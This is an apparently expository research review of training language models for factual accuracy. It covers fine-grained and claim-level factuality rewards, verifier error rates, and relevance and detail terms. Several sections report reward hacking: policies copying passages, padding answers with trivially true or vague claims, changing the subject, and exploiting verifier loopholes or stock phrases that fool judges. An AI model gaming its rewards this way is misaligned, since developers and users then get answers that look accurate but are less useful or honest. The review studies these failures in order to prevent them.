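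Using three reward models instead of the single preference model added only about 1 percent to training time. The researchers chose a separate KL weight for each method, 0.3 for the three rewards and 0.2 for preference training, and averaged all results over three runs.

### Results against preference training

The annotators who had labelled the training data also judged the trained policies' answers to 200 test questions. Both forms of reward training substantially reduced factual errors, and the policy trained on three rewards made the fewest. Preference training produced a policy that wrote more irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text than the starting policy, while the three-reward policy wrote slightly less.

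For the question about Canada's prime minister, the starting policy wrongly gave Meighen's time in office as 1920 to 1926. He served until December 1921 and again for a few months in 1926. The preference-trained policy gave the correct dates but added a sentence about his years as party leader. The three-reward policy gave only the correct dates.

The three-reward policy's answers were more complete than the preference-trained policy's on 19.5 percent of the questions (39), less complete on 9.5 percent (19) and tied on 71 percent. Chance would not easily produce a difference that large. The two policies were closer on overall quality. Annotators rated the three-reward answer better on 30.5 percent of the questions (61), worse on 24.5 percent (49) and equal on 45 percent, a difference that chance could easily produce. The three-reward policy therefore did at least about as well on overall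 quality as a policy trained directly for it, but the study does not establish that it did better.

The automatic scores for all 948 test questions show the same pattern. In the table, the relevance score is the share of sub-sentences that the relevance reward model classifies as error-free, and the factual score is the share of sentences that the factual reward model classifies as error-free. The completeness score is the average output of the completeness reward model.

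| Training | Relevance | Facts | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, 1,000 human answers (starting policy) | 0.513 | 0.749 | −0.053 |
| Imitation, all human answers | 0.508 | 0.756 | 0.044 |
| Starting policy + preference training | 0.482 | 0.781 | 0.101 |
| Starting policy + three rewards | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 |

Training the model to imitate nearly four times as many human answers barely changed the factual score. Preference training raised it by 3.2 points, about half the 6.7-point gain from the three rewards, even though it had no dedicated signal for facts. In other cases preference training reduced accuracy, and the annotators' working conditions probably explain much of the difference. They had the relevant passages and a reference answer, and they were told to base each choice on all the errors they could find.

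### Removing one reward at a time

Wu and colleagues trained three more policies, leaving out a different reward model each time, to find out what each reward contributes. The scores below come from the development questions, so they differ slightly from those above.

| Rewards used | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 97 |
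| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| Without facts | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
| Without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

Training with only the relevance and completeness rewards lowered the factual score from 0.735 to 0.640. The factual model flagged 36 percent of sentences in the resulting answers, compared with 26.5 percent for the starting policy and 17.5 percent for the policy trained on all three rewards. These answers were about a fifth shorter than the starting policy's, but if the average sentence length stayed the same, they still contained about 10 percent more flagged sentences on average.

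The researchers' reading of the outputs suggests that this happened because the policy without a factual reward learned to answer directly without drawing on the passages. Background information risked a relevance penalty, and nothing penalized an unsupported answer. One question asked how much it cost to raise the *Costa Concordia*, a cruise ship that ran aground in 2012. According to the passages, the whole disaster cost about $2 billion, including compensation, towing and scrapping. The policy without a factual reward answered that raising the ship cost about $2 billion. This answer was relevant, direct and fluent, but it gave the total as the cost of raising the ship. The policy trained on all three rewards copied the sentence about the total cost, including the list of what it covered. Its answer was longer and didn't give a separate cost for raising the ship, but it was accurate.

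This result is the study's clearest evidence that training on other rewards can reduce factual accuracy unless factual errors are also penalized. The relevance and completeness models had no factual errors among their labels, so training without the factual model did little to discourage unsupported statements. The result does not show that every reward without a separate factual component has the same effect. The overall preference score reflected factual errors through the annotators' choices, and training on it increased accuracy.

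Removing the relevance reward instead lengthened answers to an average of 179 tokens, close to the 200-token limit, as the policy copied large parts of the passages. Completeness rose to 0.742, but only a quarter of the sub-sentences passed the relevance check. The factual score also fell, to 0.771, which is harder to explain because text copied from the passages should be accurate. Careless copying may be part of the reason. The answer about the *Costa Concordia*, for example, repeated "refloating" within a list and gave the total cost twice.

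Dropping the completeness reward had the mildest effect. Answers were accurate and concise but left out useful background, and the factual score was 2.6 points lower than with all three rewards. The published ablation doesn't include a policy trained on the factual reward alone, or one trained on the overall preference score plus a factual reward. The latter would have been the most useful test for a developer who already has a general preference model.

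Lai, Wang and colleagues (2024) later ran both tests in *ALaRM*, with the same dataset, starting policy and factual reward model. Their overall score came from UltraRM-13B, a general-purpose preference model. Training on that score alone gave a factual score of 0.736, training on the factual reward alone gave 0.752, and training on the plain sum of the two gave 0.738. The sum barely improved on the overall score alone, so adding a factual reward to a preference score may do little for factual accuracy if the preference score dominates. All three figures are close to the 0.749 that Wu and colleagues measured for the starting policy. The later study trained for fewer rounds and updated only a small set of added parameters, which might explain the weaker effect.

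GPT-3.5-turbo, used as an outside judge, chose the answers of the policy trained only on the factual reward over those of the policy trained on the overall score in 56 percent of the comparisons it decided. But the factual policy's answers were about a third longer, and their detail may explain the judge's choices.

### Changing the weight on relevance

The three rewards pull in different directions during training. In the main run, the factual reward rose steadily. The relevance reward climbed during the first 250 steps and then declined, while completeness fell at first and later recovered. Eventually the three settled into a balance, and where it lies depends on the weights. Wu and colleagues kept the weights for facts and completeness at 0.5 and 0.3 and tried three weights for relevance, with these results on the test questions:

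| Setting | Relevance weight | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 75 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 99 |
| Long | 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 110 |

The factual reward had the same weight in all three runs, yet the factual score varied by 10 points. Raising the relevance weight from 0.3 to 0.4 removed most of the improvement, leaving the factual score only 1.1 points above the starting policy's. The factual reward kept the score from falling below its starting level in this range of weights, but how much it added depended on the relevance weight.

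The researchers present these settings as a way to suit both users who want a brief answer and users who want more background. They read 30 examples and found the expected differences in 24. For a question about when France joined the American Revolutionary War, the short version described French aid from 1775 and the alliance of 1778. The medium version added Britain's declaration of war on France, and the long version also mentioned the treaty between France and the United States that preceded it. All three copied most of their text from the passages.

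Longer answers were more accurate here because the additional sentences were copied almost word for word from a reliable source, which raised the share of supported sentences. A model that answers from memory has no such source, so the same change in weights could lead it to add details that may be wrong.

### Limits of the evidence

T5-large was a small model even in 2023, and much of what it had to learn was how to select text from passages. Wu and colleagues compared a few of its answers with ChatGPT's and found that ChatGPT's were mostly factual and concise but gave little background. They did not score ChatGPT with their reward models, because models trained on T5-large's errors might not recognize those of a different system. For the same reason, these reward models might miss errors made by a current policy.

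The automatic scores come from the same reward models used to train the policy, so some of the gains could come from gaming the reward. The factual model often misjudged heavily rephrased text, so copying may have raised the score even where rephrasing would have been just as accurate. The human evaluation confirms that factual errors decreased in the main comparison. People did not count errors in the ablation, so the size of the fall to 0.640 is less certain than its direction. The human count is also incomplete, because annotators did not fact-check text they had marked as irrelevant.

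The researchers released the data and code in mid-2023, and others have reused them widely. *Bone Soups* (2025) and *Merge and Guide* (2025), which both combine separately trained models to adjust the balance between objectives, still used the three reward models to test their methods. Reusing the models makes results easy to compare, but it also carries their errors into later work. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained T5 policies against reward models of varying accuracy and found that moderately accurate ones produced better policies than the most accurate ones. But the models that graded the policies had the same accuracies as those from 2023, including a factual model that misjudges about 22 percent of sentences, so grading errors could explain some of the apparent paradox.

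Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, ran a more recent test with stronger models. They trained four models with a sentence-level factual reward like that of the 2023 method, but without rewards for relevance or completeness. The training questions, some of them from ASQA, again came with passages. A separate model, not used in training, then judged whether the passages supported the sentences that each trained model had written in its own words. The figures are averages over five test sets.

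| Model | Unsupported sentences, before → after | Copied text, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.7% → 3.1% | 28.1% → 30.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.0% → 4.5% | 29.8% → 32.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9% → 10.7% | 38.0% → 42.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9% → 14.7% | 40.3% → 49.8% |

The reduction in errors therefore holds for newer models and does not depend on measuring errors with the reward model used in training. But all four models also copied more from the passages on every test set. Before training, the sentences Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself were 3.7 times as likely to lack support as those it copied, so copying was an easy way to earn the factual reward. Two other language models, used as judges, did not prefer the trained policies' answers to the original models'. Pham and colleagues then changed the reward so that copied sentences and sentences that only restate the question earned nothing.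 With that change, the policies made fewer errors than before training, copied less and wrote more supported sentences of their own.

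## Scoring factual errors: claims, evidence and verdicts

Wu and colleagues relied on crowdworkers to mark errors and on passages supplied with each question. Most questions that people ask a language model come without passages, and no developer can pay annotators to mark every answer a model writes during training. Researchers now use other language models to split each answer into claims, find evidence for each claim and check whether the evidence supports it. The reward is the answer's factual precision, which is the share of its claims that are supported.

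### From a paragraph to a score

Suppose a policy writes this paragraph about argon:

> Argon is the third most common gas in dry air. Lord Rayleigh and William Ramsay discovered it in 1894, and Ramsay celebrated with a dinner for his students. Its name comes from the Greek word for "lazy", which suits it. Both men won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1904. Welders use argon to shield hot metal from the air, and window makers put it between panes as insulation.

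The pipeline first splits the paragraph into claims, because whole sentences are often too coarse to score. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that 40 percent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. The sentence about the Nobel Prize also mixes the two, since Ramsay's prize was in chemistry but Rayleigh's was in physics.

Each claim must then make sense without the text around it. No one can check "both men discovered it in 1894" without knowing who and what it refers to, so a model replaces "both men" with their names and "it" with "argon". Early pipelines often skipped this step. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example of an extracted claim that "his" film credits include *The Game*, which doesn't identify the person.

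Next, the pipeline uses the claim as a search query and collects passages or search results. Without this evidence, a judge relies on its own memory, which may contain the same errors as the policy's. When Min and colleagues had ChatGPT judge biographies written by InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, without any passages, it estimated their factual precision at 82 percent, compared with the 42.5 percent found by human checkers. With Wikipedia passages in the prompt, ChatGPT's estimate fell to 47.6 percent.

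Finally, the judge reads each claim next to its evidence and gives a verdict. Assume that the search finds nothing about Ramsay's dinner:

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Argon is the third most common gas in dry air. | Agrees | Supported |
| Lord Rayleigh and William Ramsay discovered argon in 1894. | Agrees | Supported |
| William Ramsay celebrated the discovery of argon with a dinner for his students. | None found | Unsupported |
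| The name "argon" comes from the Greek word for "lazy". | Agrees | Supported |
| William Ramsay won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1904. | Agrees | Supported |
| Lord Rayleigh won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1904. | Disagrees: physics | Unsupported |
| Welders use argon to shield hot metal from the air. | Agrees | Supported |
| Window makers put argon between panes as insulation. | Agrees | Supported |

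The factual precision is 6/8, or 0.75. A stricter rule that rejects every sentence containing an unsupported claim would give 3/5, or 0.6.

Correcting Rayleigh's prize to physics raises the factual precision to 7/8 (0.875), and deleting the claim raises it almost as much, to 6/7 (0.857). A policy trained on a ratio therefore gains little from finding the right answer if it can leave the claim out. The rewards that Wu and colleagues summed sentence by sentence favoured correction far more strongly.

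Evaluations therefore often add a second quantity, which they call recall: the number of supported claims divided by a target number K, with a maximum of 1. A common choice for K is the median number of claims in different models' answers to questions of the same type. The final score, F1@K, combines the two:

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If K is 12, the argon paragraph has a recall of 0.5 and an F1@K of 0.6. This recall is based on the number of supported claims, whether or not they answer the question.

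### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

The three best-known pipelines follow these steps but differ in what they check and where they look for evidence. FActScore came first. In 2024, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) extended the approach beyond biographies, using GPT-3.5 as the language model and Google Search as the source, according to *HalluLens* (2025). VeriScore, by Song and colleagues, followed a few months later.

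| | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims extracted | All information in the text | All information, then a relevance filter | Only verifiable events and states |
| Making claims stand alone | No separate step | A model rewrites each claim | The extractor also sees neighbouring sentences |
| Evidence | Wikipedia | Google Search | Google Search |
| Main score | Factual precision | F1@K | F1@K |

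FActScore suits biographies, which consist almost entirely of checkable facts. Most other answers also contain opinions, advice and comparisons. A pipeline that extracts everything might turn the remark about a "modest gas" into a ninth claim, find no evidence for it and lower the factual precision to 6/9. VeriScore leaves such remarks out. Three annotators preferred its claim lists to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgements. But the annotators had to pick the list with the least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore was designed to minimize.

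Splitting an answer into claims too finely also distorts the score. SAFE extracted four overlapping claims from one sentence about Longwood House, Napoleon's residence on Saint Helena, starting with the claim that Longwood House is a place. One correct statement therefore counts several times. Some statements also lose their meaning when split. Song and colleagues discuss a sentence saying that a 1968 karate title solidified Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. Evidence that he won the title and had the reputation does not show that one led to the other.

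Changing the source of evidence seems to affect the number of supported claims less than the number of unsupported ones. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's Google Search with a Wikipedia search to save money. Its counts per answer correlated with the original SAFE's at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported claims. The language model that judges the claims can also vary. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure but with GPT-5 making the judgements, so its scores may not be comparable with other VeriScore results.

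### Supported, or only not contradicted

Under a more lenient rule that rejects only claims the evidence contradicts, the dinner claim would pass and the paragraph's score would rise from 6/8 to 7/8. The gap between the two rules can be much larger on real answers. Song and colleagues asked annotators to compare 320 claims with Google results, which supported 55 percent of the claims, contradicted 2.8 percent and were inconclusive for about 42 percent. About 97 percent of these claims would pass under the lenient rule, compared with 55 percent under the strict one.

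Nobody knows how many of the undecided claims were true. If half were, the strict rule would reject about 21 true claims in every 100, and the lenient rule would approve about 21 false ones. The strict rule therefore discourages a policy from mentioning anything obscure, while the lenient rule lets it invent details too obscure for any website to contradict.

A source is more likely to contradict an unsupported claim when it covers the subject well. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported facts in biographies by the search-based system PerplexityAI and found that a sentence in Wikipedia directly contradicted 43 percent of them. In VeriScore's open-ended answers, only 6 percent of the unsupported claims were contradicted.

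In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen and colleagues tried the lenient rule as a reward, using the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict. This avoids penalizing claims when the search returns only irrelevant pages. But the policy learned to write true statements that were less relevant, and it did worse on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality.

### The cost of a verdict

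Checking claims one at a time is slow. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that for a typical answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims, VeriScore makes 14 calls to the extraction model, 23 Google searches and 23 calls to the verification model, which takes about 100 seconds. Song and colleagues paid $1,038 to evaluate 400 answers with GPT-4-class models, or about $2.60 each. Min and colleagues paid about $4 per answer for human checking.

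In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) ran VeriScore's steps in parallel to get verdicts fast enough to use during training at Meta. Their version sends all sentences to the extraction model together, then all claims to the verification model together, and starts new searches without waiting for earlier ones to finish. This cut the average time per answer from 2 minutes to under 5 seconds.

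The speed came mostly from hardware. Eight copies of Llama-3.3-70B checked the answers on 32 H100 graphics processors, while another 40 H100s were used to train the 8-billion-parameter policy and generate its answers. One pass over about 4,000 questions with four answers each requires about 16,000 verdicts. Done one after another, these would take about 22 days at 2 minutes each, or 22 hours at 5 seconds each. At 23 claims per answer, the pass would also require about 370,000 searches.

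Checking the whole answer at once also saves time. Rajendhran and colleagues trained VeriFastScore, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, on VeriScore's outputs. It reads the full answer with about 4,000 tokens of search results, then lists the claims and their verdicts in one pass. This made the process 6.6 times faster. VeriFastScore's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with VeriScore's, compared with 0.33 for GPT-4o when it did the same task with only a few examples in its prompt.

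VeriFastScore's scores have a correlation of 0.80 with VeriScore's for single answers and 0.94 for the average scores of whole models, where errors on different answers partly cancel out. The lower figure matters more for training, because GRPO compares single answers to the same prompt. Those answers probably differ less in accuracy than answers to unrelated prompts, which makes them even harder to rank. When both systems found the same claim, they gave it the same verdict about 79 percent of the time, and VeriFastScore missed 15 percent of VeriScore's claims. These figures measure agreement with VeriScore, which also makes mistakes.

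In *Train for Truth*, Chen and colleagues dropped the claim list. Their verifier reads the whole answer once, looks for any contradiction with the retrieved text and returns a single verdict. This had two to four times the throughput of claim-by-claim checking, with four copies of Qwen3-32B on eight H100s. They also replaced live searches with up to ten web pages per question, saved before training. They found these pages by searching for a reference answer, so the pages may not cover details that appear only in the policy's answer.

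Claim-by-claim pipelines can also save money by using a smaller judge. Entailment models such as HHEM, AlignScore and MiniCheck only estimate how strongly a text supports a statement, usually as a number between 0 and 1. *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that familiar phrasing or irrelevant passages can mislead these models. All three were more accurate on claims where removing the key evidence changed the score a lot, and *FARCA* gives such verdicts more weight in training. Small general models can also come close to larger ones. In *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), factual precision scores from the 7-billion-parameter Mistral correlated at 0.95 with those from GPT-3.5.

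Large judges can reason about evidence that supports a claim only indirectly, but a policy may learn to influence them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors, mostly in mathematics and code. In one study, Llama-3-70B approved wrong answers consisting of only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase about 81 percent of the time on average, and GPT-4o did so about 15 percent of the time. Another study found that such tricks fooled verifiers that write out a judgement but not those that only output a score. A claim-checking pipeline has some protection because the judge sees an extracted claim instead of the policy's own wording.

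### How wrong verdicts change the reward

A verifier can approve a false claim, which is a *miss*, or reject a true one, which is a *false alarm*. (The research literature usually calls these false positives and false negatives.) Let m be the share of false claims it approves and f the share of true claims it rejects. If the errors are random, an answer with a true factual precision of p receives, on average,

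expected reward = m + (1 − m − f) × p.

With m at 0.2 and f at 0.1, an answer with a factual precision of 0.75 has an expected reward of 0.725, and one with 0.95 has an expected reward of 0.865. The verifier's errors therefore shrink a difference of 0.20 to 0.14. GRPO removes the constant term m when it subtracts the group's mean, because that term is the same for every answer, but the factor 1 − m − f, here 0.7, remains. For the factual reward model of Wu and colleagues, this factor was about 0.53.

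Under a KL penalty, the smaller reward difference also changes the final policy. With β at 0.1, it multiplies the odds of the more accurate answer by about 4.1 instead of 7.4, and longer training doesn't change this.

Errors in individual verdicts also add noise. Suppose two answers each make eight claims, with six true in one and seven in the other. With the same error rates and independent mistakes, the less accurate answer scores higher in 16 percent of comparisons, and the two tie in another 26 percent. Averaging over many answers removes this noise, so evaluations that report only averages can hide it. The best version of FActScore's automatic checker estimated a model's average factual precision to within 2 points. Deciding each verdict by coin toss would have come within 9 points for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, because their true averages were 42.5 and 58.3 percent.

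In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out how random errors affect a whole training run. If 1 − m − f is positive, the policy still learns, only more slowly. If it is zero, the policy learns nothing, and if it is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested a range of error rates on programming tasks. The best average reward on the unit tests was 0.892 with both rates at 5 percent, 0.869 with both at 30 percent, and 0.781 with both at 50 percent, where the verdicts carried no information. Most of the score therefore did not depend on the verdicts.

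Other results are less reassuring. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* added random errors when training two small Qwen models on school mathematics, and the loss in accuracy persisted even with far more answers per question. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, but also lower the final result when training time is limited or a KL penalty applies. In one experiment that held 1 − m − f constant, misses did somewhat more damage than false alarms.

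A developer who knows the error rates can correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two methods. The backward correction recovers the undistorted reward. In the formula above, this means subtracting m and dividing by 1 − m − f, which turns 0.725 back into 0.75. The division also magnifies the noise, especially when 1 − m − f is small. The forward correction reweights the updates so that they point in the right direction on average, and it needs only the false-alarm rate. Cai and colleagues estimate that rate during training by having a small language model recheck some of the rejected answers. *Noise-corrected GRPO* similarly estimates how often the reward flips, then removes the bias.

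Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 in a test with artificial false alarms that depended on an answer's format. With real verifiers, the two corrections raised the score by 1.2 to 2.8 points over an uncorrected rule-based reward. These experiments used mathematics problems, where each answer is either right or wrong. Error rates depended heavily on the type of verifier. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and approved no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2 percent of correct answers and approved 33.6 percent of wrong ones.

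Both corrections assume that errors are equally likely for all true answers and for all false ones, but the most harmful errors violate this assumption. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers made a checker approve any wrong answer containing the word "python". The policy learned to exploit the loophole, and its accuracy on arithmetic tasks was 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent with a clean checker. The policy did not exploit a loophole that worked only half the time.

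The true claims that factual verifiers wrongly reject are mostly difficult ones. Song and colleagues read 40 claims that VeriScore had rejected and found that the search results omitted part of the claim or did not connect its parts, but did not contradict it. Suppose a verifier rejects 5 percent of simple true facts but 40 percent of true explanations. Replacing a true explanation with a simple true fact then raises the expected reward for that claim from 0.60 to 0.95, although the answer is no more accurate.

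Recent measurements on open-ended answers suggest that even weak judges are usually well above chance. Gupta and Joshi cite a weak judge that checked answers against lists of yes-or-no criteria. Measured against the verdicts of a panel of leading models, it wrongly approved 10.3 percent of unmet medical criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8 percent of those met. For science, the figures were 19.8 and 4.4 percent. But error rates can change as the policy does. During training with the weak medical judge, the share of newly approved criteria that were unmet rose from 39 to 65 percent. A developer should therefore have people check a few hundred of the policy's claims before training and again near its end.

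### True claims that add nothing

A useless answer can score well on factual precision even if the verifier makes no mistakes. If the argon paragraph added eight obvious truths, such as that argon exists and that it is a gas, its factual precision would rise from 0.75 (6/8) to 0.875 (14/16) with both errors still in place. Jiang and colleagues tuned models to write biographies full of obvious or repetitive statements, and these models easily reached a factual precision above 80 percent without conveying any substantial knowledge.

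This can also happen unintentionally. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with VeriScore as a reward in *Train for Truth*, the model made far fewer factual errors, but its answers shifted towards general, trivially true statements. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 54.7 to 42.2.

The repair that Jiang and colleagues propose, CORE, filters the claims before the verifier sees them. It first estimates how surprising each claim is, given a few statements that hold for nearly any subject of the same type. For a biography, these might be that the subject is a person and exists. The weight of a claim is

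weight = −ln(probability of the claim, given those statements).

A claim with a probability of 0.99 has a weight of 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.05 has a weight of 3.0. CORE then selects the set of claims with the largest total weight, but never two claims where one implies the other. In practice it also subtracts a small amount from each weight, so that obvious claims get negative weights and are dropped. This would remove the eight additions to the argon paragraph and return its factual precision to 0.75.

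The weights also prevent a policy from earning partial credit by asserting every possible outcome. If an answer includes the claim that a coin toss landed both heads and tails, ordinary splitting produces one true claim and one false one, for a factual precision of 0.5. CORE keeps the combined claim because it is less probable than its parts, and since that claim is false, the score is zero.

The filtering uses small entailment models, so it adds little computation. Jiang and colleagues found that it made the scores of several pipelines much harder to inflate. A reward that used this filtering would still depend on the small models to detect paraphrases, and a policy could learn which rewordings they miss.

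### True claims in a misleading order

Checking claims separately also misses what they imply together. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, give an example in which Amy leaves her partner, Mike, after he is violent towards her, and later goes out with another man, John. A retelling that puts the outing first makes the violence look like a reaction to it, even though every event in the retelling took place.

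MontageLie is a test built from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a fluent but misleading text in the shuffled order. Automatic evaluators then scored the true and misleading texts against the source. The results below are the probability, in percent, that a true text scores higher than a misleading one, so 50 is chance.

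| Evaluator | Unit it checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore, with GPT-4o-mini | Claim | 50.5 |
| AlignScore | Sentence | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole text | 64.2 |

GPT-4o-mini did better than chance when it read the whole text but no better than chance when it checked one claim at a time, because splitting the text into claims had removed the information about order that it needed. Stronger models would probably do better on the whole text, but they could not recover that order from the list of claims.

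Zheng and colleagues propose DoveScore, a pipeline that separates events from descriptions, checks each one and compares the order of events with the order in the source. It beat the other fine-grained methods by more than 8 percent. The method requires a source that gives the true order, which a handful of search results may not do. It also targets a relatively easy case. The misleading texts came from a model instructed to present each event as happening after the previous ones, so many of them state a false order outright. A claim extractor that kept words such as "then" and "after" might catch some of these errors.

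Other texts state nothing false but mislead through what they leave out or place side by side. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that a claim can follow from its premises and still lead readers to infer more than the premises support. The survey also found no criterion guaranteeing that splitting a claim preserves its truth. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) studies AI agents that read feeds of true fragments. It distinguishes whether each fragment is true, whether the fragments together support a conclusion, and whether the reader accepts that conclusion. Claim-level factual precision measures only whether each fragment is true.

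## Scoring relevance and completeness

A policy trained only for factual precision can raise its score by saying little, staying vague or changing the subject. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen and colleagues at Meta give an example of the last from their early experiments. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" (the lawyer who fought John Lennon's deportation), the policy wrote that he is an immigration attorney, added that details about his work were not readily available, and then stated many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and had high factual precision. A model that answered every question with the same Wikipedia article would also score well.

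A factual reward therefore needs to be paired with separate rewards for relevance and completeness. Relevance is easier to score than completeness because a judge only has to compare the answer with the question.

### Meta's three-part reward

For an answer with T claims, of which the search results support F, the reward is

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ × ln(1 + F) + μ × (1 if the answer beats a reference answer, otherwise 0).

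The term F/(T + 1) is factual precision, with 1 added to avoid dividing by zero, which also slightly favours longer answers. One correct claim out of one scores 0.50, ten out of ten score 0.91, and fifty out of fifty score 0.98. The λ term rewards detail, and its logarithm makes each further supported claim worth less than the one before. For the μ term, the starting model writes its own answer and then judges which of the two answers is better.

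The judge is instructed to compare how well the answers do what the user asked, without checking facts. This should keep the judge's own misconceptions out of the reward. But the term works as a small overall preference score, which covers more than relevance, and a confident false statement could help an answer win. Chen and colleagues set μ at 0.1, so a win can offset a loss of ten percentage points of precision, or about five false claims in an answer with fifty.

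The detail term can also make up for errors. Compare a short answer with ten correct claims out of ten and a long one with 45 out of 50, leaving the relevance term aside:

| Answer | F/(T + 1) | ln(1 + F) | Reward at λ = 0.01 | Reward at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 correct | 0.909 | 2.398 | 0.933 | 1.149 |
| 45 of 50 correct | 0.882 | 3.829 | 0.921 | 1.265 |

The short answer scores higher than the long one at λ = 0.01 but lower at λ = 0.1, where the reward for extra detail outweighs the penalty for five false claims. The two answers tie when λ is about 0.019. Many readers would prefer the long answer, which has 35 more correct facts, but training at the higher setting does less to discourage doubtful claims. Suppose an answer already has 40 supported claims out of 50. Without the detail term, adding another claim raises the expected reward only if the claim has more than a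 78 percent chance of being supported. At λ = 0.1, a 70 percent chance is enough.

### What the training achieved

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,000 fact-seeking questions that Llama 4 had written in the style of real users' questions. The starting model wrote ten answers to each of 3,000 questions, each with a reasoning passage in which it recalled and double-checked details. The researchers fine-tuned the model to imitate the most accurate answer to each question. They then ran GRPO on the other 4,000 questions, without dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. Their main model uses λ = 0, so its reward has no detail term.

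The six benchmarks were LongFact, FAVA, AlpacaFact, a set of biographies, and the hard parts of Factory and FactBench. The original VeriScore measured factual precision, and GPT-4o compared each answer with the starting model's. The table shows averages over all six.

| Training | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | |
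| Imitation | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Imitation, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The hallucination rate fell from 55.0 to 31.9 percent, while the answers became more detailed. Precision improved on every benchmark, most of all on Factory, where it rose from 22.2 to 54.8 percent. Factory was also the only benchmark on which GPT-4o preferred the starting model's answers, though narrowly.

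DPO reached almost the same precision with a much lower win rate. This is not a clean comparison of the two algorithms, because the DPO pairs ranked answers by precision alone, while the GRPO reward also included relevance. The ablation separates the effects of the terms:

| Terms in the reward | λ | μ | Factual precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
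| None (starting model) | | | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

When precision was the only reward, both precision and the number of supported claims rose, so the policy did not improve its score by saying less. The extra 1 in the denominator may have helped prevent this. But the win rate fell to 43.5 percent, apparently because some of the facts were barely relevant to the question.

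Adding a small detail reward raised precision to 74.5 percent, the highest in the table, but lowered the win rate to 36.9 percent, the lowest. A developer who tracked only the factual scores would have chosen this model, even though Chen and colleagues found that its answers contained more general statements that were true but less pertinent.

Replacing the detail term with a relevance term raised the win rate to 54.4 percent. Precision was 1.6 points lower than with training on precision alone, so in this experiment the relevance term reduced factual accuracy only slightly.

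With all three terms and λ at 0.01, the policy wrote 3.8 more supported claims per answer than with only the precision and relevance terms, and 2.0 more unsupported ones. At λ = 0.1, the differences grew to 15.2 and 6.2, and the win rate again dropped below half. Factual precision fell only from 68.1 to 67.0 percent, although there were now 57 percent more unsupported claims per answer. Chen and colleagues consider both the model without the detail term and the one with λ at 0.01 reasonable, depending on how much additional information users want.

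Two answers about Bellevue Hospital in New York illustrate the improvement. The starting model invented a founder and listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as one of the hospital's psychiatrists. The trained model left out the founder and the list of notable people, and added the hospital's address. It also wrote that Bellevue had adapted to "the needs of the city", a vague remark that a claim extractor would probably skip.

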